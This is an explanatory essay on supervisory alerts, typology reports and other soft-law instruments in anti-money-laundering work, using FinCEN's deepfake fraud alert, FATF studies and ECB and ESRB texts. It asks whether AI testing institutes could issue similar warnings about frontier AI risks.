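# Supervisory alerts and typology reports as a soft-law tool for frontier AI risks

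## Supervisory alerts, typology reports and the bodies that issue them

A supervisory alert is a short official notice in which a public authority tells firms about a current risk and how to recognise or reduce it. Financial authorities have issued such notices since the 1990s, mostly about money laundering and fraud, alongside letters to bank chief executives and "typology" reports that describe how criminals carry out a crime. These texts are soft law, meaning that they guide conduct but create no legal duty by themselves. In 2026 several financial supervisors applied the same instruments to the most capable AI models, which raises the question of whether the government bodies that test those models could issue such texts too.

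American banking agencies have explained what makes their guidance "soft". In FDIC (2021), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and examines banks, explained that guidance creates no binding obligations for the public. The rule does bind the agency, and it bars examiners from criticising or penalising a bank solely for departing from guidance. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues Final Rule* (2021) explains that, by contrast, an agency can take enforcement action against a firm that violates a regulation, and must generally publish a draft and invite comments before adopting one.

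Authorities avoid that procedure both when they issue soft law and when they withdraw it. In 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives firms' reports of suspicious activity, published two alerts on the financing of settler violence in the West Bank. According to its own list (FinCEN, 2026), it rescinded both on 29 January 2025, nine days after a change of administration.

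### Five instruments, from information to command

Typologies are at the informational end of the range. A typology uses cases to describe a recurring method by which people do harm. FinCEN (1996), an advisory that passed on the findings of an international group of experts, gives an example from insurance. A launderer buys an insurance bond with a single premium, redeems it early at a discount, and receives a clean cheque from the insurer. The launderer accepts the discount because the money now appears to have a respectable origin.

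A red flag is an observable sign that calls for a closer look but proves nothing on its own. The same experts gave insurers several, including paying in cash and then backing out during the legal cancellation period, and showing no concern about heavy penalties for cancelling early. Honest customers sometimes do these things, so an insurer that treated either as proof would wrongly accuse many of them.

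An alert usually combines typologies and red flags. On 13 November 2024 FinCEN (2024) warned financial institutions about deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video made with AI. It reported that criminals were using generative AI to forge identity documents, opening accounts with them and laundering the proceeds of other frauds through those accounts. The red flags included a photo that does not fit the customer's date of birth and several identity documents that contradict one another. FinCEN cautioned that no single red flag necessarily indicates a crime. It also asked firms to include a set key term in any report the alert prompted, so that its analysts could search for those reports.

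Unlike the documents described so far, a supervisory letter tells a firm's management specifically what its supervisor expects. A supervisor is a public authority that examines firms on a continuing basis and can demand corrections. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, known as "significant institutions". On 7 July 2026 Buch, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of these banks that new AI models find and exploit software weaknesses at unprecedented speed (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Each bank was to submit an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and timelines. The ECB's Joint Supervisory Teams, which examine individual banks, would discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress.

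Two weeks earlier, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU financial system as a whole, had adopted a formal warning on the same subject. Its founding regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, tasks it with issuing warnings where it judges a systemic risk to be significant, publishing them where appropriate, and monitoring the follow-up. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) is laid out like legislation, with recitals and definitions, and appears in the EU's Official Journal. However, it is addressed mainly to authorities, which the ESRB urges to reflect the concerns in their supervisory work.

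The binding rule comes last. For the subject of both European texts, that rule is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 EU regulation that requires financial firms to manage the risks of their information technology.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who receives it | What happens to a firm that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typology report | International bodies and national offices that study financial crime | Governments, supervisors, firms and usually the public | Nothing directly |
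| Supervisory alert | A national office such as FinCEN | Financial firms; FinCEN issues some advisories privately | Nothing for ignoring the alert, but the firm still answers for any legal duty it misses |
| Supervisory letter | The firm's own supervisor | Chief executives | Examiners follow up and can demand corrections |
| Formal systemic-risk warning | The ESRB, in the EU | Chiefly public authorities | Nothing from the ESRB; the firm's supervisor may press harder |
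| Binding rule | Legislatures and regulators | Every firm within its scope | Enforcement action |

The table is in order of formality, which is a poor guide to how much pressure each instrument puts on firms. A bank's chief executive has more to fear from a three-page letter with a deadline than from a warning in the Official Journal, because the letter's senders will follow up. The labels are also loose. FinCEN issues alerts, advisories, notices and bulletins, which are hard for outsiders to tell apart. FinCEN's *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* describes them all in modest terms, saying that firms "may use" the information to improve their monitoring.

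The non-binding texts also rely on binding rules. FinCEN's deepfake alert cites the regulations on identifying customers and monitoring accounts in its footnotes, and reminds firms of their duty to report. Buch presented the ECB's request as in line with DORA. A bank breaks no rule by not reading the FinCEN alert, but if it then accepts the kind of forged licence the alert describes, it may have trouble showing that its checks were adequate. This is one of several sources of pressure on firms, and it depends on a binding rule already existing.

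### How anti-money-laundering control works

Most of the evidence about these instruments comes from efforts to combat money laundering. FATF's *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1996) defines money laundering as processing criminal proceeds to disguise their illegal origin. Governments have made private firms do much of the detecting because banks see transactions that the police mostly do not.

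Suppose a fraudster applies for an account at a US bank with a driving licence produced by an AI tool. The bank has to verify the customer's identity, commonly by asking for a current government document with a photograph. It also has to understand what the account is for, so that it can build a risk profile, and then monitor transactions. Suppose the forgery passes, and the account soon receives a run of payments and sends each one straight to an offshore digital-asset exchange, where the money is hard to recover. This pattern does not fit the profile, so an investigator at the bank re-examines the opening documents, and a reverse image search finds the customer's face in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits. FinCEN describes each of these checks as a way that banks detect, or could detect, such accounts.

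The bank must now file a suspicious activity report (SAR), as US financial firms must whenever they suspect a crime. The report goes to the financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives and analyses firms' reports of suspicious transactions (FinCEN in the US). A bank knows only its own customers, but the unit has reports from all the banks and, in many countries, from casinos, estate agents and dealers in precious metals, so its analysts can notice when the same trick turns up in many places. They can then pass leads to the police and tell firms about the trick.

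In the US, Section 6206 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires FinCEN to regularly publish threat patterns and trends from firms' filings, as the law firm bulletin Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024) explains. The resulting alerts give banks a digest of what they and their competitors reported, along with what FinCEN has learned from the police and from open sources.

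The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, sets the international standard through its Recommendations on what each country's law should require of its firms. Governments write the Recommendations into their own law, and officials from other countries review the result in a "mutual evaluation". FATF does not examine banks itself. By 2019, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the arrangement covered 205 jurisdictions, 38 as members and the rest through nine regional bodies on the same model.

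### Where typologies came from

The leaders of the G7 countries founded FATF at their summit in Paris on 14 July 1989 in response to the laundering of drug money. The United Nations had estimated the worldwide proceeds of drug trafficking at 300 billion dollars for 1987, and national police tended to lose track of the money once it crossed a border. FATF began with 16 members and a mandate to examine laundering techniques and trends, review what governments had already done, and set out what they still had to do. Studying criminals' methods was thus part of its mandate before it issued its forty Recommendations in 1990. In 1991 it began to monitor whether members were carrying them out.

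FATF's experts on typologies had met annually since 1989, but their findings stayed among officials until they released a first public report in 1996, according to FinCEN's *FATF Report Highlights Money Laundering Trends*. The report came out of a two-day meeting in Paris in November 1995, led by the head of Belgium's financial intelligence unit and attended by delegates from 19 member countries, Interpol and the UN drug control programme. They pooled what their investigators had seen, including accounts in false names, solicitors' client accounts, cash inside outbound cargo and the insurance bonds described above. They also tried to estimate how much money criminals were laundering, but mostly gave up because most members had no data to support a figure, and they could say little about how often launderers used each method.

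The part of the 1996 report most relevant to frontier AI is its discussion of "cyberpayments", meaning stored-value cards and electronic money on personal computers. The experts had no evidence that criminals were exploiting these products, but concluded that FATF should not wait and should work with vendors and users to build in safeguards early. The following year they invited people from the industry, and the participants agreed that the technology was still at an early stage and used for small retail purchases. Typology work has therefore preceded known cases at least once, although it could then offer only a list of weaknesses, with no known crime to describe.

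FinCEN sent the 1996 report to its own readers with a short covering note, and international experts' findings still reach firms through national offices. Longer studies, each on one product, sector or topic, have since replaced the annual survey. FATF published studies on football in 2009, professional money launderers in 2018 and cyber-enabled fraud in February 2026. In the last of these, FATF (2026) reports that 90 per cent of the jurisdictions it has assessed regard fraud as a major money laundering risk. FATF has kept a few other studies internal.

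Typologies can also lead to firmer requirements. In June 2014 FATF published a non-binding study of the laundering risks of virtual currencies. Guidance for governments followed, and in 2018 FATF amended its standards to cover what it now called virtual assets. The study had helped to produce a requirement that governments were expected to turn into law.

### Frontier AI and the institutes that test it

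Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models the term covers change every few months. The ESRB uses a narrower definition in its warning, limited to advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyberattack or cyberdefence, because it feared a cyberattack on the financial system. Public bodies that test the models also look at other capabilities, including helping with biological and chemical weapons and acting without human direction.

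An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and publishes findings, usually without power over the developers. Governments set up close to a dozen of them after the UK hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. The UK's institute, UK AISI, was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links to a sharper focus on national security. It tests leading models before and after release and shares the results with the companies, which use them to strengthen their safeguards. In December 2025 it published its first public overview, based on two years of tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the overview's purposes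 as transparency, public understanding and a shared evidence base. The overview describes what models can do, whereas a typology would describe what people, or the models, have done with those abilities.

The American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put CAISI's funding in mid-2025 at 10 million dollars a year, compared with an initial 100 million pounds for UK AISI. The memo proposed a much larger centre that could issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings". These would go through the National Security Council's emergency channels, so they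 would reach the president and senior officials. The memo makes no provision for sending them to the firms that build or use the models, whereas financial alerts are meant to reach firms.

The institutes also work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Their mission statement describes them as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Within a single year, the British institute, the American institute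 and the network all dropped "safety" from their names.

It is unclear whether bodies like these can change what AI developers, and the firms that rely on their models, do by publishing typologies, red flags and alerts. They have test results that few outsiders can match, and soft law would let them publish without waiting for a legislature. But FinCEN's readers already have a legal duty to look for suspicious customers, and the ECB's letter came from supervisors who can inspect the bank on site. In most countries, an institute that published the same kind of text would have no such inspection powers, and its readers would have no comparable duty.

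## How case reports become red-flag lists

The legal duty to report makes financial firms read FinCEN's alerts closely, and the reports they file supply the raw material for those alerts. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 4.8 million SARs from US financial firms and lists ten public alerts, advisories and notices for the same year. To produce an alert, analysts sort the reports by criminal method, describe the method, work out which parts of it a bank could see, and publish the result. FinCEN then asks firms to mark later reports with a set phrase. The deepfake alert of 13 November 2024 (FIN-2024-Alert004) illustrates each step.

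### Sorting the reports and describing the method

*Statement by Dara Daniels* (Daniels, 2024), testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, describes how FinCEN's Research and Analysis Division organises this work. One office covers cybercrime and new technologies, and another covers corruption, drug trafficking, terrorist financing and similar crimes. FinCEN's categories can be very broad. When it sorted the fraud and cybercrime in its 2021 reports into ten typologies, the largest was "general fraud", with 1.2 million reports, about a third of all the SARs it received that year. An analyst learns little from such a category about how the criminals worked.

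From 2023 onwards, more firms described suspected deepfakes in their reports. FinCEN combined those reports with open sources and information from police and other agencies. It did not publish the number of reports, and much of the evidence in them is suspicion. A bank investigator, for example, can often tell that a driving licence is forged but not what software the forger used. FinCEN therefore wrote of accounts opened with identities "suspected to have been produced" with generative AI.

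FinCEN also picks topics for reasons other than reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Targeting Illicit Finance* (2019), advisories also signal current police interests, and Congress directed FinCEN in fiscal year 2014 to issue one on human trafficking. FinCEN was then publishing fewer than ten advisories a year on average, and a complex one could reportedly take up to six months to prepare. For deepfakes, at least ten months passed between the first rise in reports and the alert.

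The alert covers two groups of schemes, and the evidence for them differs. In one group, criminals try to get past the bank's identity checks. They alter a genuine photograph or generate a new one, and combine it with stolen or invented personal details to make a "synthetic identity". They use this to open an account, where they collect money from cheque fraud, card fraud, loan fraud or false unemployment claims. Some use the account as a funnel account, into which several people pay cash for an accomplice to withdraw in another part of the country. FinCEN found all of these methods in firms' own reports.

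In the other group, criminals deceive the bank's customers or a company's staff, for example by imitating the voice of a relative in trouble or of an executive who wants an urgent transfer. For these cases FinCEN relied mostly on other agencies' warnings and on the press, including a February 2024 CNN story about a finance worker who paid out 25 million dollars after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. FinCEN wrote that criminals had "reportedly" used AI in this way, a weaker claim than it made about the forged documents.

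### From the method to the signs

A bank sees only a small part of most crimes, so a description of the method is of little use to it on its own. Daniels illustrated this with "pig butchering", a scam in which a fraudster befriends someone online and persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. The fraudster spends more than 100 days on average building the relationship, shows the victim invented profits, and demands "taxes" when the victim tries to withdraw. Almost all of this happens in private messages. The bank sees only its customer making unusually large transfers to a cryptocurrency exchange, so the red flag has to be a change in the customer's behaviour, even though the customer is the victim.

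FinCEN did the same for deepfakes and listed nine red flags. Besides the mismatched photo and the contradictory documents, they include a photo that matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces, a photo or video that detection software marks as fake, and signs of AI-written text in the customer's profile. Others arise during identity checks, when a customer may refuse multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The customer may also use a third-party webcam plugin during a live video check, or ask to switch channels because of repeated technical problems. The last two are location or device data that do not fit the documents, and a new account with rapid transactions, many reversed payments, or large payments to gambling sites or digital-asset exchanges.

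The webcam plugin shows how an analyst can derive a red flag from a forger's method. A forger who has only a generated face must still pass a live video check. One way is to play a prepared video through software that the bank's system treats as a camera. Some identity-checking products can detect that software, so the bank has something to look for even when the fake face is perfect.

Other flags, such as those about device data and new accounts, apply to fraud in general, as American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* pointed out. They are still useful, because banks often discovered forged documents by re-checking an account that had behaved suspiciously. The general flags drew attention to the account, and the specific ones helped explain what was wrong with it.

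FinCEN warned that no single red flag is conclusive, so firms should consider the surrounding facts before deciding that a transaction is suspicious. It recommended live checks but noted that some criminals may be able to answer the prompts with synthetic audio and video.

Firms report only the forgeries they notice, so FinCEN's analysts learn most about forgeries that were poor enough, or accounts that were used recklessly enough, to attract attention. If a forger passes every check and then uses the account modestly, no firm files a report, and that forger's habits do not reach the red-flag list.

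### The phrase that brings the reports back

FinCEN asked any firm that reported a case connected with the alert to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in field 2 of the form, which holds the firm's note to FinCEN, and in the narrative, where the firm explains its suspicion. It also asked them to add the key terms for the underlying crime, such as a romance scam.

Key terms make related reports searchable. Without them, one bank's investigator might write "synthetic ID", another "AI-generated licence" and a third just "fake document", and no search would reliably find all three among millions of reports. FinCEN's early key terms were often ordinary words, such as "HUMAN TRAFFICKING", "SYRIA" and "COVID19", which a firm might write for reasons unrelated to the advisory. The newer ones are mostly codes that nobody would type by accident. By July 2026 the list had grown to more than eighty entries,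 so a compliance officer needs some care to pick the right one. The deepfake term was still on it. FinCEN sometimes asks for more than a key term. In its pig-butchering alert, FinCEN (2023) told firms to tick the box "Fraud-Other" and write "Pig Butchering" beside it, and FinCEN (2026) asked for the same box in a July alert on the theft of student aid.

Tagged reports become the evidence for the next publication. FinCEN issued an advisory on the financial exploitation of elderly people in 2022, and in April 2024 it published an analysis based largely on the reports firms had filed in response. Within a year of the 2023 pig-butchering alert, firms had filed thousands of reports citing it, which contained dozens of variations on the scheme FinCEN had described. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of scam reports up to the end of 2025, together with a new alert and new red flags.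 The 2023 alert had explained how a scammer treats a victim. After more than two years of reports, FinCEN could also describe the scammers' suppliers, including online marketplaces where the operators of scam compounds buy ready-made accounts and laundering services.

This process is somewhat circular. Daniels told the subcommittee that FinCEN's analysis informs its advisories and also draws on the reports that the advisories generate. If an alert mentions webcam plugins, banks will look for them and report them, and the next analysis will find many of them. A tag is evidence that a bank thought a case fitted the alert, which is weaker than evidence that the crime took place. Case outcomes established independently of these reports would help, and the Congressional Research Service notes that advisories typically include cases that police have investigated or courts have decided. The deepfake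 alert includes no such cases, and the closest it comes is the CNN story in its footnotes.

### Warning before the cases exist

FinCEN could not have written its deepfake alert before firms began to report deepfakes. Some texts try to describe crimes before cases are reported, such as FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, published in December 2025, which FATF calls a "horizon scan". FATF (2025) said that October that the report would examine "a few case studies" for governments and firms to consider. About half of the report covers case studies, and the other half covers crimes that AI might make possible.

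The case studies come mainly from a roundtable in June 2025 at which authorities from several countries described incidents they had seen. In one, criminals used deepfakes of senior executives in a video conference to get the finance chief of a multinational advisory firm to transfer 25 million dollars. In another, fraudsters made a fake news broadcast in which well-known presenters reported on the share offering of a fraudulent company. They moved the proceeds into cryptocurrency wallets they had opened by using deepfakes to pass identity checks. The country's financial intelligence unit uncovered the scheme by combining reports from banks and cryptocurrency firms with complaints from the public.

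These are real events, but FATF removed the names of the countries and firms, so outsiders cannot check the details or tell whether they have seen a case before. The video-conference fraud closely resembles the one in the CNN story that FinCEN cited. If they are the same, a bank that reads both documents could count one fraud twice. The scan's list of warning signs is not independent confirmation either, because FATF took it from the practice of national units and cited FinCEN's alert as an example.

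In the second half FATF turned to what it called "known-unknowns", and the language changes to "could" and "may". It set out four scenarios:

- Criminals use AI to produce invoices and other paperwork that make the movement of stolen money look like ordinary business.
- A professional launderer builds AI agents, meaning systems that take actions without a person directing each step. The agents shop and gamble online and pass small sums through a chain of accounts, choosing moments when the risk of detection is lowest.
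- AI agents recruit and manage "mules", people who lend their bank accounts to criminals, and push millions of dollars a month through hundreds of such accounts and online gambling sites.
- A specialist in evading sanctions uses an AI system to search laws and company registers, find countries with weak controls, and rank routes for moving money and goods.

FATF wrote that several of the scenarios came from real cases but did not mark which. This is a serious gap, because readers cannot tell what kind of evidence supports each one. The mule scheme reads like an anonymized police case, while the sanctions adviser seems more hypothetical. A bank deciding how to spend this year's budget would want to know whether either has happened.

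None of the four comes with red flags, which is to be expected because analysts derive them from evidence left by past offenders, and these offenders are imagined. FATF instead offered general techniques, such as analysing networks of accounts and testing a bank's monitoring against simulated agents. A further risk it described would be difficult to turn into red flags, because launderers could train a model on large numbers of normal transactions and have it generate payments that statistically resemble salaries or trade. FATF also expects criminals to train AI on published typologies to avoid the signs they describe.

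Scenarios, however, can reach firms in time to be useful, whereas reports lag behind crimes and alerts lag behind reports. FATF's experts also had no known crime to describe when they discussed electronic money in 1996, and AI agents are developing faster than stored-value cards did. Less than a year after the horizon scan, GCFFC, a coalition of public authorities, companies and civil society groups, reported in *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) that criminals now rent AI agents along with fraud kits and laundering services. The report summarises discussions among about 170 participants at a summit in Vilnius, so it is expert opinion rather than a set of cases, but it is consistent with FATF's scenarios. A bank could reasonably use the scenarios to decide which of its defences to test, but not which customers to investigate.

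### The arithmetic of a red flag

Even a red flag that analysts took from real cases will usually pick out far more honest customers than criminals. The reason is the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases checked. Two other quantities matter. The detection rate is the share of fraudulent accounts that raise the flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest accounts that raise it. Together they determine how many of the flagged accounts are really fraudulent:

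share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a bank has 10 million accounts, of which criminals opened 1,000 with forged identities, a base rate of 0.01 per cent. The bank's software for detecting suspicious photos catches 80 per cent of the forgeries and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest customers. It therefore flags 800 fraudulent accounts and 99,990 honest ones, so only about 0.8 per cent of the flagged accounts are fraudulent. Staff would have to open roughly 126 files to find one forgery. At ten minutes a file, reviewing every flagged account would take about 16,800 hours, or a year's work for some ten people.

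Suppose the bank investigates an account only when it has the photo flag and also shows a rapid run of payments to risky recipients, and that this payment flag has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the photo flag. If the two flags are independent, their rates multiply. The bank then detects 64 per cent of the forgeries, and its false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 per cent. About 39 per cent of the accounts that staff investigate are now fraudulent, but 360 forgeries escape detection, up from 200.

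| Rule for investigating an account | Fraudulent accounts found | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo flag alone | 800 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| Photo flag and payment flag, independent | 640 | about 1,000 | 39% |
| Both flags, where one in five honest customers with the photo flag also raises the payment flag | 640 | 19,998 | 3.1% |

The improvement depends almost entirely on the two flags being independent. This means that honest customers who raise one flag are no more likely than other honest customers to raise the other, and that the same holds among fraudsters. The last row of the table drops this assumption for honest customers, and most of the gain disappears. Even if every forgery that raised the photo flag also raised the payment flag, the share would still be under 4 per cent.

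Red flags are seldom independent in practice, because a single innocent circumstance can set off several of them. Three of FinCEN's nine flags, based on visible inconsistencies, reverse-image searches and detection software, concern the same picture. A bad scan of an old passport photo could plausibly trigger two of them, and a bank that treated these as two pieces of evidence would be counting the same problem twice. A recent immigrant might have identity documents from two countries that spell a name differently, a phone that still appears to be abroad, and a poor connection that interrupts the video check, which would raise three or four flags on an honest customer. False alarms therefore fall repeatedly on the same kinds of customer, and requiring more flags before acting does little to spare them.

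Flags are closer to independent when they depend on different things. Whether a photo looks artificial has little to do with how quickly money leaves the account, which is a good reason to combine the two flags. Banks did something like this when they went back to the opening documents of accounts that had behaved oddly. Another remedy is to search where fraud is more common. If 1 in 100 of the accounts opened online last month were fraudulent, about 45 per cent of those caught by the photo flag alone would be fraudulent, with no improvement in the software.

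Banks cannot do this calculation from the alert because FinCEN published none of the three rates for any of its nine flags. FinCEN would struggle to obtain the false-alarm rate from SARs. A firm files when it is suspicious, so a customer whose odd photo turned out to have an innocent explanation usually does not appear in the database. The analysts can see which signs suspected fraudsters show, but not how many honest people show them too. Banks could count the customers they flagged and then cleared, and including those counts would make a list of red flags much more useful. Some of the rates will also change over time. For example, the flag for AI-written text must produce more false alarms as more honest people use chatbots to fill in forms.

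If FATF's fear about imitation came true, launderers' payments might resemble normal ones so closely that they raised flags exactly as often. The detection rate would then equal the false-alarm rate, and by the formula, the share of flagged accounts that were fraudulent would equal the base rate. At the invented bank that is 1 in 10,000, the same share the staff would expect to find by picking accounts at random.

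## Why firms follow warnings that do not bind them

People who have advised US banks report that banks mostly read official guidance and act on it, even though FinCEN attaches no penalty to ignoring an alert. The reasons they give have little to do with the guidance's accuracy. A bank that worked out how many honest customers a red flag catches for each forger might reasonably decide to ignore the flag.

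The broadest evidence on those reasons comes from Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). Between September 2016 and July 2017, Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people across eight fields of regulation, including medicines, pollution and banking. Earlier studies had mostly looked at one field each. About half the interviewees worked in industry and a quarter in agencies, and most of the rest came from advocacy groups and unions. Of the 100 outside government, 58 were former officials. Parrillo began with well-connected contacts of the Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and asked each interviewee for further names.

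This method helps explain how pressure works, but it is a poor way to measure how common that pressure is. Banking specialists made up at most 11 per cent of the sample, or about 15 people, although their accounts agree closely.

### A general duty and a specific text

In its deepfake alert, FinCEN reminds firms of their reporting duty under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the main US law against money laundering. It also cites a regulation under the Act that requires banks to have "appropriate risk-based procedures" for monitoring their customers.

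The regulation leaves open which procedures are appropriate, and an alert supplies some of the missing detail. Before November 2024, a bank could have argued that looking for webcam plugins during a video check was more than the law required. That argument is harder to make now that FinCEN has described the technique to every bank in the country. The wording of the duty has not changed, but a bank plausibly has to do more to meet it.

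Without such a duty, the same text has much less effect. Celeste Monforton, a former analyst at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), told Parrillo that employers would tend to ignore guidance on a hazard that no binding rule covered, but that she had seen them demand guidance on rules OSHA had just made.

### Examiners, and the staff who deal with them

A team of US bank examiners typically visits for a few weeks, reads whatever internal documents it chooses, interviews staff and reports to its agency. The agency gives the bank a confidential rating, and a poor one can hold up a merger or a new branch. Most banks answer to more than one agency, so many have a team on site about once a year. The largest banks have examiners on site all year.

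No bank complies with every rule all the time. According to a former senior Federal Reserve official who had counselled banks, they therefore follow guidance to earn goodwill, hoping that an examiner will treat their next mistake as an honest one. If an examiner asks whether a bank has reviewed the agency's guidance, the bank does not want to reply that "it was only guidance". Another adviser recalled an examiner who criticised a bank by citing an article he had written himself for a Federal Reserve magazine. The adviser thought this improper, but the bank gave way to avoid a fight. The European Central Bank's letter on AI-enabled attacks relies on the same kind of relationship between supervisor and bank.

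Compliance officers add to the pressure from inside the firm. Many are not lawyers, and the former Federal Reserve official said they "don't care" whether an instruction comes from a rule or from guidance. They copy agency bulletins into the bank's own policies, which employees then have to follow.

Interviewees disagreed about whether agencies punish firms that depart from guidance. Several lawyers and executives who deal with the Food and Drug Administration thought the fear overblown, because its reviewers base their decisions on the data. But a firm that fears retaliation will follow guidance whether or not the fear is justified. There is better evidence that cooperation benefits firms. Parrillo cites a statistical study of air pollution enforcement between 1993 and 2003, in which firms that reported their own violations received fewer inspections afterwards.

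### Proof that the firm had been told

If something later goes wrong, a public, dated alert is evidence of what a firm knew or should have known. This matters most where the law punishes deliberate wrongdoing more heavily than carelessness, as the Bank Secrecy Act does. Parrillo's clearest examples are from health care, where one lawyer described a failure to follow guidance as a "bad fact" on the question of criminal intent. Prosecution is a credible threat in that field. In fiscal year 2016, cases brought by a single federal task force on Medicare fraud sent 290 people to prison, for more than four years on average. Guidance can also help a defendant, since an honest attempt to follow it suggests no intent to break the law.

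Many firms want to avoid an investigation even if they expect to win, because of the legal bills, the distraction and the publicity. Parrillo reviews research on how share prices react to news of enforcement. In accounting fraud cases, companies lost about seven times as much market value as they went on to pay in penalties and damages. In pollution cases, the publicity caused no extra loss, apparently because the victims were not the companies' customers. If that holds more widely, a warning about harm to a firm's own customers should get more attention from the firm than a warning about harm to other people.

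### Courts, insurers and competitors

In a negligence case the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a claimant will naturally point to an official warning that described the danger and the precaution. Guidance can also reach a court indirectly. A former lawyer at the Food and Drug Administration told Parrillo that consumers had sued food companies based on the agency's warning letters, which relied on guidance. Large companies could handle these suits, but small ones suffered. Parrillo found little published data on how often this happens.

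Legal scholars have argued far more about judicial deference, the practice of courts accepting an agency's reading of the law, than about other reasons firms follow guidance. Yet only four of Parrillo's interviewees mentioned deference as a reason to follow guidance, and only one discussed it at any length. Most firms never expect a dispute with an agency to reach a judge. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes has therefore probably done little to reduce the pressure on firms to follow guidance.

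The evidence is weaker for insurers. Cyber insurers commonly ask applicants whether they use multifactor authentication, which FinCEN's alert also recommends. But insurers can see from their own claims that multifactor authentication works, so the overlap does not show that official texts influence premiums.

Competitors and contractors spread guidance to firms that might never read it. Makers of household appliances buy and test each other's products, and at least one has reported a rival to the Department of Energy for failing to meet the department's standards. Many small medical practices hire billing companies that study Medicare guidance closely, so the practices comply without reading it themselves. Banks can do the same if the vendor of their identity-checking software has built in the red flags. Auditors probably spread guidance too, because they need some standard for judging whether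 a bank's controls are adequate, and an official list is readily available.

Competitors also make agencies less willing to grant exceptions. If an agency lets one firm depart from guidance, that firm gains an advantage and its rivals complain or ask for the same treatment, so the agency finds it easier to refuse everyone.

### When firms feel free to depart

OSHA is Parrillo's main example of weak guidance. It gives no advance approvals, its fines often come to a few thousand dollars, and it has so few inspectors that the average employer could expect a visit roughly once a century. A former OSHA manager with 29 years' service said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Monforton had also worked at the agency that regulates mines, where inspectors visited each mine four times a year and operators took a steady flow of guidance for granted.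 Both agencies protect workers and belong to the Department of Labor, so the frequency of inspections probably explains much of the contrast.

Expertise also makes firms more willing to question guidance. The largest companies mostly keep up with OSHA's guidance, but some of their safety staff know more than the agency does.

Some firms do not care about an agency's goodwill. David Vladeck, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, said that guidance could not have changed the behaviour of companies running debt-settlement scams. The Commission sued about 25 of them in slow, separate cases while many others carried on. It could act quickly enough to drive them out only after it had made a binding rule.

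Even a closely supervised bank will resist guidance if enough money is at stake. A former consultant in consumer finance guessed that a bank might antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth 100 million dollars, but not over one worth 10 or 20 million. She pointed out that many projects to serve poor customers were in the smaller range, so guidance meant to reduce banks' risk could block them in practice.

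Some firms instead ask permission to depart from guidance. The chief regulatory officer of a medical device maker occasionally did this with the Food and Drug Administration. He challenged only a specific part of the guidance, relied on scientific arguments, and almost never brought a lawyer.

### Is it a rule in disguise?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires US agencies to consult the public on binding rules. It exempts interpretations and policy statements because these are supposed to leave firms free to act differently. If firms have no real choice, an agency can get the effect of a rule without consulting the public. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favours less regulation, makes this complaint. The legal scholar Robert Anthony made the most influential version of it in 1992, arguing that agencies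 often coerced firms this way on purpose. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Washington quoted him at length when it struck down an Environmental Protection Agency document on the risks of PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals.

Parrillo accepts that firms often have no practical choice about following guidance, but disputes that officials intend to coerce them. He argues that the pressure comes mostly from licences, inspections and penalties that Congress created, and that firms would feel it whatever officials intended. If agencies could not lawfully issue guidance knowing that firms would follow it, most could issue none. He proposes that agencies give written reasons whenever they let a firm depart from guidance, and then allow the same departure in similar cases. This takes staff time that many agencies do not have.

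Parrillo's reply deals with the charge of bad faith but does less for the firm, which still had no chance to comment. He partly concedes this, and thinks an agency that refuses all departures from its policy simply because it is sure the policy is right should make a proper rule. By that standard, a list of red flags is fairly harmless, because a bank is expected to look more closely but is not forbidden to do anything. A letter in which a supervisor demands an action plan by a fixed date is much closer to a command.

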